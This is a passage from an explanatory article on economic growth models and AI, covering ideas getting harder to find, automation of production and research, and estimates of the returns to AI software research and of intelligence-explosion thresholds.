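The boost fades in every row, but it lasts for generations when β is 0.5. The third row corresponds to an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu, which Trammell and Korinek cite. Ekerdt and Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research, and that this accounts for part of the apparent decline in research productivity. After adjusting for this, they estimate λ/β at about 3/5, almost twice the usual figure. Adding more AI researchers need not lower their average ability, since a lab can run many copies of its best model.

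### Product variety as another explanation

In the 1990s, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young, Peter Howitt and others explained the same record without assuming that research becomes less productive as knowledge accumulates. Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* starts from Jones's observation that bigger markets in the rich countries brought more R&D but stagnant or declining growth. The proposed reason is that a larger economy also supports more products, each of which needs its own research. For example, consumers gain from having more kinds of contraceptive to choose from, but improving all of them takes more researchers than improving one. In the simplest version, with N products,

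g = δR/N.

If the number of researchers and the number of products both double, growth stays the same.

These models bring back the possibility of a permanent growth effect. If the number of products depends only on population, a tenfold increase in research effort puts ten times as much research into each product, and growth rises tenfold permanently, as in Romer's model. But if cheaper research leads firms to launch ten times as many products, growth returns to its old rate. Consumers keep the extra variety, so the result is again only a level effect.

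Some evidence supports this explanation. Ang and Madsen studied 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and estimated φ at 0.98 after allowing for product variety, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024). At that value, a boost to research per product would fade so slowly that no practical forecast could distinguish it from a permanent one.

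The American record is harder to explain in this way. If the number of products follows population, growth should depend on the share of people who do research, yet that share tripled without faster growth. To fit the record, the number of products must have grown about as fast as research effort, and much faster than population. The theory also depends on exact conditions as much as Romer's does, because φ must still equal one and the number of products must rise in exact proportion to the extra research. Population size also still matters. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows that in models based on nonrival ideas, a larger population generally raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

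### Patents, productivity and missing growth

Bloom and colleagues infer economy-wide growth in ideas from TFP, which assumes that ideas and productivity grow together. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, drop that assumption. They match American patents to census records of every private firm with employees from 1977 to 2021, then examine separately how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth.

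The totals follow the familiar pattern, with R&D roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. Earlier researchers had found a fall, and Fort and colleagues also find one when they count only publicly traded firms. Even among those firms, the ratio rose for heavily cited and breakthrough patents.

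Within a given firm, the link between research spending and patenting has also strengthened. A 1 percent increase in R&D spending was associated with 0.26 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48 percent more by the 2010s. Firms that patent more see faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship has not weakened. But the growth not explained by a firm's own patents has fallen. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

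These results are hard to reconcile with a φ of −2.1, which implies fewer new ideas per researcher as the stock of ideas grows. But they do not by themselves show that φ is one, as in Romer's model. If φ were 0.5, patents per researcher would still rise, and a research boost would fade, though much more slowly than with a φ of −2.1. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find, and that their estimates do not establish cause and effect.

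Other studies reach similar conclusions. Almeida and colleagues report that Klüppel and Knott estimated φ to be between 1.02 and 1.24, using a direct measure of firms' research productivity. Klüppel and Knott agree that aggregate research productivity has declined but suspect that the cause is how firms organise research. Mi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of American manufacturing by Ando and others, which found that R&D had become better at producing useful ideas, but that rivals made those ideas obsolete sooner.

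The case for β = 3.1 is therefore weaker than the case for some positive β. If constant research effort could sustain constant growth, it would be difficult to explain why growth held steady for more than a century while research effort rose. But the estimate of 3.1 assumes that harder ideas account for all the missing growth. If weaker spillovers or faster obsolescence caused part of it, the true β is smaller, and a boost from AI would last longer than the tenfold example suggests.

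### Population growth and the supply of researchers

The formula λn/β also suggests that growth without AI could slow, because population growth explains little of past growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) uses the formula to separate the sources of that growth. According to Almeida and colleagues, Jones finds that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent a year by which American living standards have risen over the past 75 years. The rest came from better education, a better allocation of workers and resources, and a rising share of people in research.

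None of those other sources can contribute to growth forever. People cannot keep spending more of their lives in school, and the gains from letting talented people into jobs that suit them end once those people are no longer kept out. If λ/β is one third and the population grows 1 percent a year, living standards grow about 0.3 percent a year in the long run.

This affects the baseline in the AI-baseline delta. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1 again, but research effort growing by only 1 percent a year from now on, idea growth without AI falls from 1 percent to about 0.65 percent over 30 years. With a tenfold boost to research effort at the start, idea growth in year 30 is about 1.1 percent, which is close to today's rate but nearly twice the rate without AI. The stock of ideas is also 75 percent larger than it would be without AI.

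A shrinking population has more drastic consequences. In a companion article, which Almeida and colleagues also summarise, Jones shows that the stock of ideas then approaches a ceiling, and "living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes". If population falls by 1 percent a year, world output stops growing after 85 to 250 years.

In the tenfold example, if research effort shrinks by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas never exceeds 1.6 times its present size. A tenfold boost at the outset raises that limit to about 3.1 times.

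Jones sees two possible sources of new research effort. The first is talented people who never had the chance to become inventors because they lived in China or India before those countries developed, or because they were women who faced barriers to a research career. Bringing them into research could raise growth for decades, but their number is finite. The second source, which Jones notes in the paper's 2021 version, is AI that could augment or even replace human researchers.

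In this model, AI would have a lasting effect on growth only if its research effort kept increasing. With β = 3.1, research effort must grow by 31 percent a year to keep ideas growing at 10 percent a year. Human populations grow far more slowly than that, but computing can grow that fast, at least for a while. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which effective research effort grows about fivefold every year, and calculates that technology would end up some 50 times as advanced as at the start. At the usual pace, the same progress would take more than 300 years. How long research effort could keep growing like this depends on who pays for the computers, and therefore partly on how fast output grows.

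## What changes when machines can replace labour in production

Output could grow much faster even without new ideas. Machines that could do everything workers do would remove the diminishing returns to capital in Solow's model. Firms could then add labour by building machines, and invest the extra output in building more.

### Growth from building more machines

Suppose machines do all the work, including making more machines, and each unit of capital K produces q units of output a year, so that Y = q·K. People invest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year. Capital then changes by

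dK/dt = s·Y − d·K = (s·q − d)·K.

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital. Output grows at the same rate as long as q is fixed:

g = s·q − d.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, derives this equation and points out that 1/q is the ratio of capital to output. If q is 0.5, producing a dollar of output a year takes two dollars' worth of machines. With 5 percent depreciation, growth depends on q and the saving rate as follows:

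| Output per unit of capital (q) | Saving 20% | Saving 30% | Saving 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.33 | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 25% | 55% |

A higher saving rate raises the growth rate permanently, unlike in Solow's model. If growth without AI would be 2 percent a year, a q of 0.5 and a saving rate of 30 percent give an AI-baseline delta of 8 percentage points for as long as the equation holds. An isolated country that saved 60 percent would grow 15 percentage points a year faster than one that saved 30 percent, even with identical technology.

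Nobody knows what q would be in a fully automated economy. An economy whose capital is worth three years of output has a q of about a third, but people now do much of the work. Latham-Proença has no credible estimate for a fully automated capital stock, which would include robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. At a q of 0.2 and ordinary saving rates, a machine-only economy would grow more slowly than today's. Machines that can do every job would therefore bring fast growth only if they were also cheap relative to what they produce.

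Growth of 10 or 25 percent a year is fast but still exponential. It becomes superexponential only if q keeps rising. If q starts at 0.5 and rises by 2 percent a year, with saving at 30 percent, output growth starts at 12 percent and passes 30 percent after 39 years. For growth to be hyperbolic, higher output would have to make q rise faster, for example by funding automated research.

In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, the labour share generally falls towards zero once the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one. This can happen even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people.

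### When more output meant more people

Labour was reproducible for most of history. When food supplies grew, so did the population, and more people produced more output and more ideas. Kremer's 1993 test of the scale effect used a model of this process. In a simple version, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the population P, so it equals νP. The population, in turn, grows until each person has just enough to live on. If land accounts for a third of output, 1 percent more ideas can support 3 percent more people, and

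dP/dt = 3νP².

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with people in place of output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used it to argue that growth could accelerate again. Around 1880, families in rich countries began having fewer children even as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. More output no longer meant more people, and growth per head in the leading economies stopped accelerating. AI workers would restore the link between output and the number of workers, because firms could spend additional output on building more of them. In Korinek's account of the same sequence, land was the bottleneck before industrialisation and labour has been since, but advanced AI makes labour reproducible again.

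The evidence for the historical part is suggestive. Growth of world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. David Roodman fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and it reaches infinity in 2047. His full model, which allows for random shocks, gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

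Extrapolating from these figures is risky. If the interval had shrunk by the same factor once more, growth would have reached 30 percent around 1940. Davidson agrees that models of this type predict faster growth than the world has had since 1960, and attributes their error to the demographic transition. Sharply diminishing returns to research might explain it instead. Davidson replies that in several growth models, output would have kept accelerating despite these returns if population had still risen with output.

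A more basic dispute is whether growth ever accelerated smoothly. The ancient figures are very uncertain, and most research on long-run growth describes a single step up around the industrial revolution. Roodman's model fits that period poorly, because growth then rose faster than the model predicts. Kremer's comparison of five regions that developed in isolation supports the smooth account. He found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But other differences between the regions could explain part of the match. For example, Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia.

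The step view doesn't rule out explosive growth either, because another step could follow. The historical data therefore show that growth rates can rise far above past levels, but they are too weak to predict when the next rise will happen. The argument from Y = q·K doesn't depend on these data.

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. This combines a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. The first estimate predates the current generation of AI systems, and the second is mainly a judgment about economics. By contrast, every economist in a survey that Davidson cites was 90 percent confident that growth per head would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. The survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention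 AI as a possible cause of faster growth.

### Models of an economy with machine workers

In 2001, Robin Hanson published one of the first models in which machines can replace labour, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Machines are expensive at first and do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, but eventually they do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves. The progress-output gap would then almost disappear, because output would grow about as fast as the machines improved. The result depends on computing continuing to improve at that rate.

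Hanson also observed that full automation doesn't require cheaper machines. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the cost of a robot never changes, but rising wages eventually make it worth buying. If a robot costs four times as much per year as the worker it replaces, and wages rise by 2 percent a year, the two will cost the same after 70 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to exceed 30 percent a year, with no new technology at all. Their production function is the standard one, except that labour includes AI systems. Using figures for the US economy, they find that the cost per AI worker must be no more than

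$150,000 × s^(10/7).

The estimated cost of enough computing power to match a human brain is about $15,000, assuming that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain and that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. A saving rate of 20 percent is then enough. But if matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. The 20 percent figure also ignores depreciation. If chips and other capital lose 30 percent of their value each year, the necessary saving rate is about 40 percent.

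Physical work is a bigger omission. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at about $100,000. Adding that to the cost of every AI worker would raise the necessary saving rate from 20 to 83 percent. But the price of computing hardware was halving about every two and a half years when they wrote, and at that rate it would fall to a sixteenth of its level in a decade. So the case for explosive growth without new ideas is much stronger for office work than for an economy that also has to build robots at current prices.

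Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculate the saving rate rather than assuming it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), they model the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. In their fully automated economy, savers earn a return of q − d. They invest until that return equals ρ + ηg, where ρ is again impatience and η is the preference for steady consumption. Growth is therefore

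g = (q − d − ρ) / η.

Latham-Proença uses q = 0.5, d = 0.10, ρ = 0.04 and η = 2, which give growth of 18 percent a year with 56 percent of output invested. The 18 percent is an illustration based on these chosen values, not an estimate from data. At a more familiar investment rate of 25 percent and 5 percent depreciation, the same growth would require a q of 0.92.

Epoch AI's GATE model, which Potlogea and Ho describe, adds the production of AI chips and improvements in hardware and software. In its default simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of all tasks, and exceed 30 percent once AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. Potlogea and Ho add three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent when AI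 can do 40 percent of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation.

These results depend on enormous investment. The model's best policy for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output, because full automation would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year workers earn. Adding the first two obstacles lowers the investment only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why real investors spend so much less, and they consider the model's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE also leaves out robotics and the time businesses take to adopt new technology. Its results are therefore better evidence that growth can be rapid despite slow progress in some tasks than evidence of when rapid growth will start.

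*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) gets smaller numbers because it averages over the years in which an AI workforce builds up. The simulations compare a world in which AI can replace workers entirely with one in which it only assists them. Between 2025 and 2045, growth is faster in the first world by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6 points. The gap depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing supports and how much of its output the economy invests in computing. In about 2 percent of simulations, the economy with AI workers grows more slowly because those workers are inefficient and computing is scarce.

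In the 2026 version of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. This conclusion depends on machines being good substitutes for labour across the economy, including in making more machines. They are less sure that automating research alone would have the same effect.

### Land, energy and materials

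Machines need space, power and raw materials, and people cannot make more land. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. If the share were a constant 5 percent, 1 percent more capital would raise output by 0.95 percent instead of 1 percent. With an initial q of 0.5 and a saving rate of 30 percent, output growth would slow from 9.5 percent to 6.6 percent by the time capital had grown a hundredfold.

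Growth would eventually stop without new ideas, but continued technological progress makes the limit much less severe. If land's share is constant, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by that share. With a land share of 5 percent, technology that improves by 1 percent a year therefore sustains output growth of 20 percent a year. In this example, growth would start at 10.5 percent and climb towards 20 percent over many decades.

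If machines are a poor substitute for land or energy, the share of income going to the owners of those resources would rise, and output would stop growing unless technology allowed more output from the same resources. The room for expansion is large but finite. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface. If land and energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30 percent a year would fill the habitable land in 16 years and bring energy use level with all that sunlight in about 32. At 10 percent growth, the land would last 44 years. These limits would permit a period of explosive growth, but not a long one unless each unit of output needed less and less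 land and energy.

Materials are a weaker constraint. Trammell and Korinek argue that the rare-earth metals in electronics are spread thinly throughout the earth's crust, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them.

### Construction delays and saving

Even with enough resources, factories and power stations take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investment and finished equipment lower the predicted growth rate only slightly. Expanding the entire capital stock by about 30 percent a year is harder. They note that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent. Davidson adds that individual companies grow by 30 percent.

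Neither precedent is conclusive. China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, and a fast-growing company can hire workers and buy equipment from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole cannot do. AI workers could speed up construction, but nobody has observed by how much. Davidson thinks it less than 50 percent likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth, but calls the arguments on both sides speculative.

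People might also choose to save less once they expect to be much richer. In Korinek and Suh's formula, raising η from 2 to 4 halves growth to 9 percent and cuts the investment rate from 56 to 38 percent. Saving also depends on who owns the machines. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital save more than wage earners, so automation could raise total saving. But if retired people own most of the capital and spend it down, saving could fall. Lower saving would lower the growth rate, but if q keeps rising and η is constant, growth still accelerates.

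### Work that people want humans to do

Some services may be valuable because a person provides them. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. If machines could build machines but consumer goods still needed people, growth in consumption would depend on how well capital substituted for labour in making those goods. With an elasticity of substitution of exactly one and a capital share of 40 percent, capital growth of 10 percent a year would raise consumption by 4 percent a year. With an elasticity below one, the limited supply of human work would hold back consumption however many machines there were.

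Erdil and Besiroglu respond that output could still rise a great deal before reaching that limit. In their calculation, people move into the tasks that require humans, and machines supply everything else in unlimited quantities. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one third, output would become 32 times as large if 10 percent of tasks required humans, and 8 times as large if 25 percent did. An eightfold rise is a one-time increase in the level of output, so its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. Growth would be about 30 percent a year if the increase took 8 years, but only about 7 percent if it took 30.

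## What changes when AI does the research

In the semi-endogenous model, a tenfold boost to research fades because research effort afterwards grows no faster than before, while ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI systems do the research, effort can grow much faster, because better software lets the same chips do more research and higher output pays for more chips.

Suppose that every 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas raises research effort by k percent. The growth rate of ideas, g = νR^λ/A^β, is then proportional to

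A^(λk − β).

After a one-time boost, k is zero, so growth slows as ideas accumulate. If λk equals β, growth is steady. If λk is greater than β, each advance speeds up the next, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

### Machines in the idea production function

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which machines do some of the research. If machines do a share f of research tasks and people do the rest, a simple version is

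R = K^f L^(1 − f) and dA/dt = νRA^φ,

where K is capital and L is the number of human researchers. The loop runs through the whole economy: new ideas raise output, people invest part of the extra output in machines, and the machines produce more ideas.

Consider what happens if capital increases by 1 percent. Research effort rises by f percent, which eventually raises the stock of ideas by f/β percent. Output rises by the same percentage at first, then further as people invest more. If α is capital's share of income, the total rise in output is 1/(1 − α) times the initial one. Capital grows in line with output, so the original 1 percent leads to a further increase of

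f / ((1 − α)β) percent.

Growth accelerates if each round of the feedback loop is bigger than the last. With β = 3.1 and a capital share of 40 percent, each round is only 0.54 times as big as the last even when machines do all the research, so automation raises growth without making it accelerate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, for example, long-run output growth is 1.54 percent a year with no automation of research and 2.16 percent with full automation. The AI-baseline delta is permanent but only about 0.6 percentage points.

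With Ekerdt and Wu's smaller estimate of β, 1.67, fully automating research would put the economy at the threshold, since 0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1.

This model treats all research as one activity that helps researchers only by raising output. But research on AI software and chips directly increases the amount of research that AI can do.

### A technological loop and an economic loop

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. They call growth explosive when it is superexponential, whether or not it exceeds 30 percent a year. With four sectors, the condition for this is

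fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- fY is the share of the work in producing goods and services that AI does.
- fS, fH and fA are the shares of research work that AI does in software, computer hardware and all other technology.
- βS, βH and βA measure how fast ideas get harder to find in those three fields.
- α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share.

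The condition follows from what determines the amount of AI labour, X:

X = S × H × K.

Here S is the amount of work software gets out of a unit of computing, H is the amount of computing a dollar's worth of chips provides, and K is now the amount invested in chips. If X grows by 1 percent a year while the number of human workers stays fixed, research effort on software grows by fS percent a year, so in the long run software improves by fS/βS percent a year. In the same way, chips improve by fH/βH percent a year.

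Output grows by fY percent a year because AI does part of the work of production. It grows by another fA/((1 − α)βA) percent because AI improves general technology, as in the 2017 model. Investment in chips grows as fast as output. Adding the growth rates of S, H and K gives the left side of the condition. If the total is more than one, growth of 1 percent in AI labour causes growth of more than 1 percent, and the growth rate keeps rising. (This derivation sets λ to one and assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between AI's tasks and people's.)

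The terms fS/βS and fH/βH form a technological loop, which can run even if investment in chips never changes. The terms fY and fA/((1 − α)βA) form an economic loop, which works only because higher output pays for more chips. Growth can accelerate even if neither loop is self-sustaining. For example, if each contributes 0.6, either one alone would die out, but together they add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, so growth accelerates.

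The machine economy described by Y = q·K is a special case in which AI does all the production and none of the research. This means fY is one and the other terms are zero, so growth is exponential. Automating any amount of research would then make growth accelerate.

### How much automation would be enough

Bloom and colleagues' data provide two of the three β values. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 percent a year while the density of transistors grew by about 35 percent, so βH is about 0.2. For general technology, βA is 3.1. Setting βS to one and the labour share to 0.6 gives these results:

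| Work that AI takes over | Left side of the condition if AI does all of it | Share AI must do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1.0 | 100% |
| Software research | 1.0 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5.0 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.54 | out of reach |
| Software and chip research | 6.0 | 17% |
| All four | 7.5 | 13% |

Growth could therefore start to accelerate when people still did 87 percent of the work in every sector. Fully automating software research alone, by contrast, would bring the economy exactly to the threshold, and software would keep improving at a constant rate.

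Chips account for two-thirds of the total in the last row. If βH were one instead of 0.2, the threshold would rise from 13 to 28 percent for all four sectors, and from 17 to 50 percent for software and chip research. The low value of βH comes from decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors, and it may not hold as silicon approaches its physical limits.

Passing the threshold also doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates. If AI did 14 percent of the work in all four sectors, the left side would be about 1.06, and growth would accelerate very gradually.

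### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all the software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

With the β values used above, the left side of the condition in this scenario is

0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33.

Software research brings the total to one, and most of the rest comes from chips. The total stays above one unless βS exceeds about 1.5. If βH were one, a βS of 1.15 would be enough to prevent acceleration.

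The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so six years is not a forecast of when a singularity might happen. It also implies a very large progress-output gap for much of the period, meaning that AI systems could improve enormously before output grew much faster. When AI does only 5 percent of the work of production, 10 percent more AI labour raises output by about half a percent, even after investment has adjusted.

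### Estimates of the returns to AI research

To estimate βS, researchers usually compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. When progress is steady, βg equals λ times the growth rate of effort. With λ = 1,

βS = growth of research effort / growth of software efficiency.

Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles if a new method needs half as much computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), both efficiency and research effort triple every year, which makes βS equal to one.

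Neither growth rate is certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of software progress, and the next table shows the βS that each implies if research effort triples each year. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied βS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 2.7 |
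| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 1.2 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 0.9 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 0.5 |

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but not all staff are researchers. If research effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, βS would be 0.63. Companies also publish little about the computing power they use for experiments, which counts as research effort too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have grown much faster recently than earlier data suggest.

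Other researchers have used longer records from particular kinds of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill. It reports how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The table inverts these figures to get βS.

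| Estimate | Evidence | βS | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 1.2 | 0.9–1.9 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models and growth in lab staff | 0.9 | 0.4–2.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 0.8 | 0.3–2.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 0.8 | 0.5–1.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 0.25–1 |

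All of these are well below the economy-wide figure of 3.1, so the returns to software research do seem unusually high. It is much less clear whether βS is below one. Most of the central estimates are below one, but only the range for language models lies entirely below it.

Small differences around one have enormous consequences. Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort is proportional to S. With λ = 1,

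dS/dt = νS^(2 − βS).

If software efficiency is initially growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, it follows one of these paths:

| βS | Efficiency after 1 year | After 4 years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 times | – | Singularity after 1.8 years |
| 0.8 | 3.5 times | 38,000 times | Singularity after 4.6 years |
| 1.0 | 3.0 times | 81 times | Triples every year |
| 1.2 | 2.7 times | 23 times | Progress keeps slowing |
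| 2.0 | 2.1 times | 5.4 times | Progress keeps slowing |

With a βS of 0.8, efficiency is less than a third higher after one year than with a βS of 1.2, but more than 1,600 times as high after four years. A measurement error that would hardly matter for describing past progress therefore determines whether the model predicts a singularity or a slowdown.

### Software progress and computing power

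Nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers measure how much AI capabilities have improved, work out how much of the improvement larger training runs explain, and attribute the rest to software. It is a residual, like TFP. The usual assumption is that capability C is the product of software efficiency and training compute T (the computing power used to train a model):

C = S × T.

Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and others that this equation is wrong. Many advances in software have helped large training runs much more than small ones. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues consider

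C = min(S, T) × T,

in which better software helps only if there is enough computing power to use it. Suppose S and T both rise from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000, and an analyst who divides it by T concludes that software has become ten times as efficient. AI researchers then raise S to 1,000, but nobody adds any chips. The usual equation predicts a capability of 100,000, whereas in this example it stays at 10,000.

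If AI development works at all like this, estimates of βS from years when computing power was growing rapidly will exaggerate what automated research could do with a fixed stock of chips. A more optimistic explanation is that companies may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they knew they would soon have more chips. Researchers who expected no more chips would look for other methods, and nobody knows how many they would find.

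Training data raise a similar problem. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pretraining data is probably a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce more data for later stages of training.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Most estimates of βS treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, because some number of first-year computer science students could then outdo a leading AI scientist. Tadepalli's model separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

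A self-sustaining acceleration requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back research. If only capability improves, AI spreads the same computing power over more tasks without adding any labour.

To measure efficiency, Tadepalli mainly uses the decline in the computing that AI models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combining this with three estimates from training, Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of one.

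Tadepalli measures capability with the time horizon, developed by the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in 50 percent of attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work people still do. The capability ratio is 3.45, far above the threshold, once the part of the trend that comes from more computing power is removed.

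Tadepalli then runs 200,000 simulations that vary these inputs within their plausible ranges. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of them, and in another 37 percent only efficiency falls short. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produces a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

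The high capability ratio may be too optimistic because it assumes that software tasks with known completion times represent AI research as a whole. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which are a major cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent.

### The loop before full automation

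AI already speeds up some research, so the feedback loop may be partly running. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. A 1 percent increase in software efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, so a one-point gain corresponds to an efficiency increase of about 15 percent (1/0.065). With βS equal to one, progress therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

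For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported that one of the company's models made them about four times as productive. Scores had risen 16 points since early 2025, so this is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it seemed to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

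This conclusion also depends on βS. If βS were 0.53, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8 percent per point, and a gain of 9 percent would pass it. With the chess estimate of 1.2, the threshold would be about 18 percent.

Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for the wider economy. AI might become much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making training code run faster, without improving as quickly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. The progress-output gap would widen rapidly while the AI-baseline delta stayed small.

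### The time each round takes

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, but a better AI system cannot help with research until it is built. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go around the loop once. Ord shows that a singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, because a finite number of rounds cannot produce an infinite result, however much each round adds.

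Ord illustrates this with a model from Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers design the chips they run on, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, chips are 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five. From then on, growth is exponential, at 16-fold a year.

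Growth can be superexponential for a while without approaching a singularity. Ord thinks this is much more likely than a true singularity, and expects that progress would eventually level off as AI approached some limit.

Generation times also vary between kinds of research. Ord's examples range from seconds for rewriting the code that surrounds a model, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to the most advanced chipmaking process. This weakens the case for rapid acceleration through chips. Under Davidson and colleagues' condition, automating 20 percent of chip research is enough, but the condition omits the time engineers need to turn a design into a working factory.

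Ord raises the further problem that these models usually measure progress by efficiency, so they predict an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent, which might make progress faster than the models predict. But even unlimited computing power might not make current methods work for tasks where success is hard to measure.

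### AI agents attempting AI research

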